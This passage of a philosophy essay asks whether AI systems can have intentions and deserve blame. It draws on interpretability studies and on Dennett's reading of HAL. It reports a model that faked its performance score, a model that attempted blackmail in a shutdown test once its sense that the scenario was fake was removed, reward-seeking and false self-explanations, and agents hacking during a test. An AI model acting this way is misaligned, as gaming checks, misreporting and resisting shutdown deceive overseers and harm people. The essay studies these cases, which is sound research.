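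In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) argue that technical education won't be enough to stop users from seeing minds in chatbots. Humans evolved to detect agency in many kinds of system, they say, and social cues trigger this tendency most strongly. A fluent chatbot gives off such cues all the time, and people can't switch off their response by remembering that a computer is producing the words.

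They describe a test named after Alex Garland, who wrote the film *Ex Machina*. A system passes the Garland test if a user thinks it is conscious while knowing that it is artificial. In the weak version the user may have no idea how the system works, while in the strong version she understands the mechanism reasonably well. They also imagine an "anti-Garland" test, which a system passes if it keeps telling the user that it isn't conscious and she concludes that it is conscious and lying. They compare these cases to placebos that can help patients who know what they are taking.

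Only the strong version bears on Weizenbaum's remark, and the evidence for it is thin. Pollak and colleagues say that current systems already pass the Garland test for a significant proportion of users, but most of those users probably know little about how the systems work. They also cite a finding that messages are no less persuasive when readers know an AI wrote them, but this may show only that a good argument persuades people whoever wrote it. In another study they cite, people who knew more about computers were neither more nor less likely to trust invented AI products described in human terms. This finding is more relevant, but it concerns trust in a description rather than the impression that something is acting.

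Their most useful example is a study of children and a robot. When the children learned that the robot lacked human psychological capacities, they saw it as less human in some respects and trusted it less, but they felt just as close to it. Knowledge may also have left the feelings of Weizenbaum's secretary unchanged, and it doesn't stop people from seeing a bully in Heider and Simmel's triangles.

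The same division could apply to blame. Someone whose chatbot has just deleted a year of photographs may swear at it, then name the company that sold it when a friend asks who is at fault. Pollak and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a lesson in computing would prevent the swearing. Such a lesson might still change the answer to the friend's question, given the belief that programming limits what a machine can do. To find out, a researcher could explain exactly how the chatbot deleted the photographs, then measure the owner's anger separately from his opinion about who was to blame.

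## Can an AI system whose workings can be read still have intentions and deserve blame?

To explain exactly how a chatbot deleted someone's photographs, an engineer would have to look inside it. In one way this is easier than looking inside a person, because engineers can record every number in a language model as it runs, while nobody can record every neuron in the bookkeeper's brain. But engineers train these models on text instead of writing rules for them, so they don't know in advance what the numbers mean. Interpretability research tries to work out from a model's internal activity what the model represents and how it computes its output. If this research succeeds, an AI system could become the first real example of Greene and Cohen's transparent bottleneck.

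### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Single artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each does several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network that imitates the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They traced how the features influenced each other as the network produced an answer, then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to check that its output changed as expected.

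When they gave the model the sum 36 + 59, they found two routes running side by side.

| Step | Rough route | Last-digit route |
|---|---|---|
| Features for the input | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Features that act like an addition table | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Features for the result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

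Neither route is enough to give the answer. But only one number close to 92 ends in 5, and the model's output was 95.

When the researchers then asked the model how it had got this answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. They traced the computation in this longer exchange and found the same features as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while training on the answers themselves produced the two routes.

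So the model's account of its method was false, much like the explanations that Delgado's patient gave for turning his head. But the findings support the simplest explanation by reasons, that the model wrote 95 because someone had asked for the sum of 36 and 59, since the same features are active in other tasks that require addition. In one of these, the model had to complete a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 by supplying the year, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", its prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

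An experiment like this could also test what an AI system reports about its motives. Suppose again that the system keeps the firm's books and moves the client's 5,000 dollars, and that it reports choosing his account because he seldom reads his statements. This report is weak evidence, since the system may only be imitating how people explain themselves. But if engineers could find and suppress whatever inside it represents how seldom the client reads his statements, they could see whether the system still chose his account.

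Lindsey and colleagues found something closer to an intention when they asked the model for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". An internal state therefore represented a future result and influenced the steps towards it. The bookkeeper's plan to record a payment to a supplier had the same role in the theft.

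The researchers report that they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were the successes, and even in those they think they captured only a small fraction of what was happening inside the model.

### Words a model is ready to say

A newer method looks for the concepts that a model could put into words if asked. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) calculate how a tiny change in a model's internal activity would alter its output, both immediately and later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand texts to separate a general readiness to say a word from the way the model happens to use a concept in one text. This method, which they call the Jacobian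 lens, produces a ranked list of words for each point in the model's processing.

In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "soccer" ranked high on the list. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

They also divided the model's representation of a concept into the part the lens picks out and everything else. The lens part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the remainder was swapped. A model seems to have a small set of representations that it can report and reason with, and much more processing that it can't report. The researchers compare this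 to the difference between conscious access and automatic processing in people, but take no position on whether models feel anything.

Some of the words look like evidence of bad intentions. In one evaluation, a later model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. When it decided on the edit, the lens showed "realistic", which the researchers think reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation".

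In another evaluation, Sonnet 4.5 was acting as an assistant with access to a company's email. It read that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before it had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the patterns for about thirty words of the "fake" kind. The share of runs in which the model stated that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180. If the runs were independent, chance would put all 13 attempts in the altered half only about once in 10,000 times. (They were not fully independent, because the researchers used only six versions of the scenario.)

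This result is more informative than the word "manipulation" because the researchers changed the model and observed the effect. It suggests that something like a belief that the emails were fake had helped keep the model from blackmail. Removing thirty patterns may have disturbed other things too, but the model's written reasoning began to treat the shutdown as real, as one would expect. In most of the altered runs it still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

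### From concepts to beliefs and goals

The researchers describe these findings with words such as "planning" and "intent", even though the findings are mechanistic. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that finding beliefs and goals should be one of the aims of the science, whereas someone who thinks that mechanism replaces reasons might see such words as loose talk that will disappear as the science improves. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a "thought log", a second system that would use the computational facts about an AI system to list what it believes, wants and intends over time.

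A list of active concepts would not be enough. If a system is representing "kill" and "humans", it might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete sentence leaves open what the system is doing with it. Suppose the AI system that keeps the firm's books has this log:

- Judgement (probability 0.9): the client will not read this month's statement.
- Goal: move 5,000 dollars out of his account.

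A fraud-detection program might make the same judgement in order to check the client's account more carefully. The concepts of a client, a statement and an account would be active in both systems, although only one of them threatens the client. The word "manipulation" is ambiguous in the same way, because a model honestly describing someone else's fraud might also be ready to output it.

Chalmers explains how researchers could work out what a system's internal states represent from its computation. They could look at what usually makes a state active (information) and what the state then does (use). In one study he describes, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and learned to read from its activity which squares held black tiles. When they altered the activity so that a black tile read as white, the network made moves that suited a white tile, so both kinds of evidence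 indicated that the activity represented the tile's colour.

Researchers have edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, it doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. It is unclear whether a state that links the tower to Rome but not Rome to the tower is a belief. Chalmers also notes that the existing methods work mainly for beliefs, and that it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. This is a serious gap for blame, because the client cares most about what the system was trying to do.

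Chalmers considers the objection that one could predict everything from the algorithm. He replies much as McCarthy and Dennett did, and adds that such a prediction would not explain why the system acted. He allows that predictions from the algorithm will often be better. The thought log supports the conclusion about the Martians because we calculate the log from the mechanism, so someone who knew the whole mechanism would have better evidence about beliefs and goals than anyone has now.

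Many people deny that AI systems have minds. Chalmers avoids that dispute by speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has when it represents the temperature and aims at 70 degrees. This broad sense is sensible for predicting behaviour. But nobody blames a thermostat, so finding a goal in this sense can't settle whether a system deserves blame.

### Learning from the apes

Researchers can also overinterpret a machine's behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare studies of AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its makers did not want, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They think the ape researchers credited their animals with too many human traits, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They recommend that people who study scheming avoid these mistakes.

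The falsified score file is an anecdote in this sense. To interpret "manipulation" there, we would want to know how often the word appears when a model types true values into a similar file. Gurnee and colleagues make such comparisons elsewhere. They examined a model trained to please the automated graders used in its training, and found "reward" and "bias" at the start of its replies to ordinary questions. Neither word ever appeared in an otherwise similar model without that training. The warning also applies to innocent explanations, so someone who insists that a model was "only predicting words" when it edited the file should have to say what result would count against this.

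We can explain behaviour by reasons without reading any internal activity. Suppose several AI agents break into another company's computers during a test of their hacking skills, and investigators can read the messages the agents sent each other. The agents might have wanted to steal the answers to the test, or to find out how its scoring program works.

An investigator who works out which of these the agents wanted is explaining the break-in by their intentions, as a detective ordinarily does. Both motives fit the break-in, but the agents would probably discuss different things beforehand and look for different things once inside depending on their motive, so the records can favour one over the other. Investigators should be cautious, because what a model writes about its own reasoning can be false, as the example of adding 36 and 59 shows. But a message that other agents act on is harder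 to dismiss than a report made afterwards, because the message helped cause what they did.

### Did HAL commit murder?

A fox that takes a chicken means to, but nobody thinks it is blameworthy. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills most of its spaceship's crew after two of the astronauts plan to disconnect it. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) asks what a machine would need besides intention before we could hold it responsible.

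The law requires a guilty mind but not guilty feelings, so a murderer who feels nothing is still a murderer. Dennett thinks that purposes and beliefs, which many programs already have in some form, would meet this requirement. His example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game. Its designer did not find the winning moves and could not have beaten Kasparov himself. Dennett therefore credits Deep Blue with the win rather than its designer, just as Kasparov gets the credit for his own wins rather than his teachers.

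But Deep Blue knows only chess and can't even consider cheating. Dennett adds three requirements for moral responsibility:

- It must have beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires, so that it can notice and criticise what it is doing.
- It must know enough about human life to have at least a modest understanding of what its actions do to people.
- It must be open to reasons, so that new evidence and argument can change what it does.

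Current language models plainly have more of this than Deep Blue did. Dennett expected a machine to need years of childhood in a robot body to learn about human life, but language models have learned a great deal about it from text. They also show hints of the self-monitoring he had in mind. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to copy out a sentence without thinking about a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept appeared anyway, and a word beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent for the version of the model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. The researchers suggest only tentatively that the model was assessing its own thinking, since the instruction itself might have produced the words.

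To be responsible, the bookkeeper needs to know what she is doing and why it is wrong. She doesn't need to be able to describe how she chose which finger to type with, just as most people can't say how they recognise a face. The false account of the addition therefore doesn't count against the kind of self-knowledge that responsibility requires.

Whether a model understands why something is wrong is much harder to establish. It can explain very well why theft is wrong, but its explanation of carrying the 1 showed that a good explanation may not reflect how it produces its behaviour. Stronger evidence would show that the wrongness affects what it does, and Gurnee and colleagues found some. They trained a model to give honest, principled reflections if someone interrupted its work and asked for them. Another model graded its dishonesty on uninterrupted tasks from 0 to 1, and the score fell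 from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. Representations of words such as "ethical" and "honest" had become more active inside the model, and when the researchers removed a set of these, the score rose to 0.22. So representations of ethical ideas can affect what a model does. This does not show that the model grasps how the client would feel about losing his money, but a court does not require a callous thief to grasp that either.

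The excuses Dennett considers for HAL are ones we use for people. HAL might have gone mad under the strain of the mission. Its training might have amounted to brainwashing, if it could no longer think for itself afterwards. Dennett also considers self-defence. He would tell a jury that disabling HAL was assault but not murder, because the astronauts could have restored its memory. If HAL did not know this, its ignorance might excuse it, and some of the blame might pass to those who trained it. None of these excuses depends on HAL running on circuits. Dennett holds that a machine with an invented past would have the same moral standing as one that had lived through those events, if both had the same capacities. Pereboom would object that Plum's manipulators could say the same about Plum.

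### Free will without randomness

Two philosophers have recently argued that AI systems can have free will. Christian List, in *Can AI Systems Have Free Will?* (2025), says we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an intentional agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it then does. In his view, we should not look for a mysterious ingredient, randomness in the program or behaviour that nobody can predict.

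List argues that a computer can meet the condition about alternatives even if its program is deterministic, because the alternatives exist at the level of the agent. He argues the same about people. Suppose we know that the bookkeeper owes rent, has access to the account and has not yet decided whether to steal. Many brain states fit this description. Some lead to theft and others don't, so both futures are open relative to the description, even if each brain state allows only one.

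A critic will say that this openness only reflects our ignorance of the agent's exact state. The objection is stronger for a machine, because an engineer can know its state. If she saves a model's settings, its input and the random numbers it uses to pick words, she can run it again and in principle get the same reply every time. The participants in Rose and colleagues' experiment could only imagine restarting the universe just before Jill's choice, but an engineer can actually restart a model. List can reply that explanations in terms of goals and options do not mention the exact state and remain the best explanations even for someone who knows it. This defends the idea that a system really chooses, but it will not satisfy Steward, who requires that the choice be open given the entire past. Using fresh random numbers each time would not give the system any more control.

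Frank Martela (2025) applies List's conditions to agents built from language models. His two examples are a fictional assassin drone and Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft by setting itself goals, planning how to reach them and revising the plan when it fails. He argues that the only workable way to understand either is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions, and he calls this "functional" free will. He does not claim that such agents are conscious.

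The phrase "only workable" makes the claim depend on what we can work out. If interpretability succeeded completely, we would have another way to predict Voyager, and it would be odd if the agent lost its free will because of that research. List's wording is safer because an explanation in terms of goals can still be good after other explanations become available.

The larger difficulty is that functional free will is fairly easy to have. The chess computer Deep Blue had goals, considered alternatives and made the move it selected. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence, without assuming human-like intentions or any moral responsibility. They point out that even experts slip into language that assumes such systems understand, which is disputed. Free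 will in List's sense is probably necessary for blameworthiness, but a system that has it must still meet Dennett's requirements.

Lima and colleagues report that some critics say it is meaningless to punish a machine that can't suffer, or that responsibility requires consciousness. The objection about suffering is strong against retributive punishment but weaker against the judgement that a system did wrong. Its strength against resentment is somewhere in between. Strawson described resentment as a response to ill will, and it is unclear whether a system that feels nothing can bear anyone ill will or can only have goals that conflict with theirs.

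It is also unclear what the client would be blaming. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and the copy he reproaches may have no record of the transfer. Lacking that memory doesn't clear the system, just as a thief is still to blame for a crime he has forgotten. But the thief is one person, and it is an open question whether all the copies share the blame for what one of them did.

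### Would being readable excuse a machine?

Suppose an AI system met every requirement for blame, and engineers could read all of its workings. Someone might say that it couldn't be to blame, because the engineers could see exactly why it did what it did.

The bookkeeper and the system have each moved 5,000 dollars out of a client's account, for comparable reasons and both knowing it was wrong. Engineers can read the system's workings, but nobody can read hers. If being readable excused the system, the arrival of a perfect brain scanner would excuse her, although nothing about her or the theft would have changed. Eagleman was right that culpability can't depend on the state of technology, and this applies to machines as well. Either both are excused or neither is, unless they differ in some other way.

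Engineers who read a system's workings might find such a difference. If they found a table of stored replies, or a person steering the system from elsewhere, the blame would belong to someone else. Like finding a tumour in the bookkeeper's brain, this would be a discovery about one particular system, and another system might pass the same inspection.

Engineers can also change a system, which may be what people have in mind when they say a transparent machine can't be responsible. Someone who can turn "soccer" into "rugby" has a power over the model that nobody has over the bookkeeper. If an engineer had put in the goal of stealing just before the transfer, the system would be like Plum when the neuroscientists press their button. But being able to alter a system is different from having altered it. If surgeons learned to edit intentions, people whose brains they never touched would still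 be responsible for what they did.

Being able to edit the system does give the client less reason to argue with it. He may see no point in reproaching something whose goals an engineer can quickly correct. This is Strawson's objective attitude, and it is easier to take towards a machine because managing it works so well. But whether blame is useful is a separate question from whether it is deserved. There is also a moral objection to editing the bookkeeper, because she is entitled to be reasoned with. Whether any machine has the same entitlement depends on its other characteristics, not on how well anyone can read its workings.

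Being able to read a system's workings could even make blame better justified. The client has to infer the bookkeeper's intention from a false entry and her messages. With a reliable thought log, he could know whether the system had meant to steal or had confused two accounts.

### What the makers knew

Most current AI systems probably do not deserve blame, or at least nobody can show that they do. When one of them causes harm, people therefore try to hold its makers or users responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes they are not responsible either, which leaves a "responsibility gap" in which nobody is a suitable person to hold responsible for the harm. As Lima and colleagues summarise his argument, people are responsible only for what they could control and foresee, but a machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that its makers, owners and users could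 neither control nor foresee.

Here, the people who might be blamed are excused by their own ignorance. The maker who did not know what her machine would do is like the bookkeeper with the forged letter. Greene and Cohen were concerned with onlookers who do not know how an act came about. Better interpretability reduces both kinds of ignorance, with opposite effects on blame. Greene and Cohen forecast that someone who sees the mechanism will blame less, but on Matthias's argument, a maker who sees it has lost her excuse.

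Suppose the company that sells the bookkeeping system examines it before release and finds that the concepts "fake" and "hidden" become active whenever it records a certain type of transfer. If the company sells it anyway and clients lose money, it can't claim that nobody could have known, as it might honestly have done before there were tools for examining the system's workings.

Even then, the excuse would have been weaker than Matthias suggests. In the forged letter case, Dennett asked whether the person had reasonably good evidence for her belief. A maker who releases a system that nobody can predict may not know which harm it will do, but she does know that it is unpredictable. We don't excuse a man who lets an unfamiliar dog loose in a playground because he couldn't foresee which child it would bite. The responsibility gap seems real only where the makers took reasonable care, the risk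 was worth running and the harm was still a surprise. In those cases perhaps nobody is to blame, as with some medical accidents, though someone may still owe the victim compensation.

Philosophers have suggested several ways to close the gap. Some treat every AI system as a tool, whose behaviour results from the decisions of its designers and users. Others propose that a person of high enough standing accept responsibility in advance, as some makers of self-driving cars have promised to do. Lima and colleagues worry that companies will let a machine take the blame for decisions it explains.

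A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars people and companies sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not address whether AI systems have intentions or free will, and it doesn't need to, because an employer can be liable for what an employee did in the course of her work even though she has both.

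An injured person still has to prove a case against the developer, who can dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was not foreseeable or argue that others were at fault. Interpretability will matter most to the argument about foreseeability, because a company that found warning signs will struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm. That claim may be easier to make for a company that never looked for them, and if courts accept it, companies will have a reason not to examine their systems.

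Courts can avoid this by asking what a careful developer would have checked, not just what this one knew. They would also have to avoid giving a developer too much credit for finding nothing dangerous. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their methods could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing is only modest evidence that a model is safe. A developer who relied on that result alone would have known its limits too.
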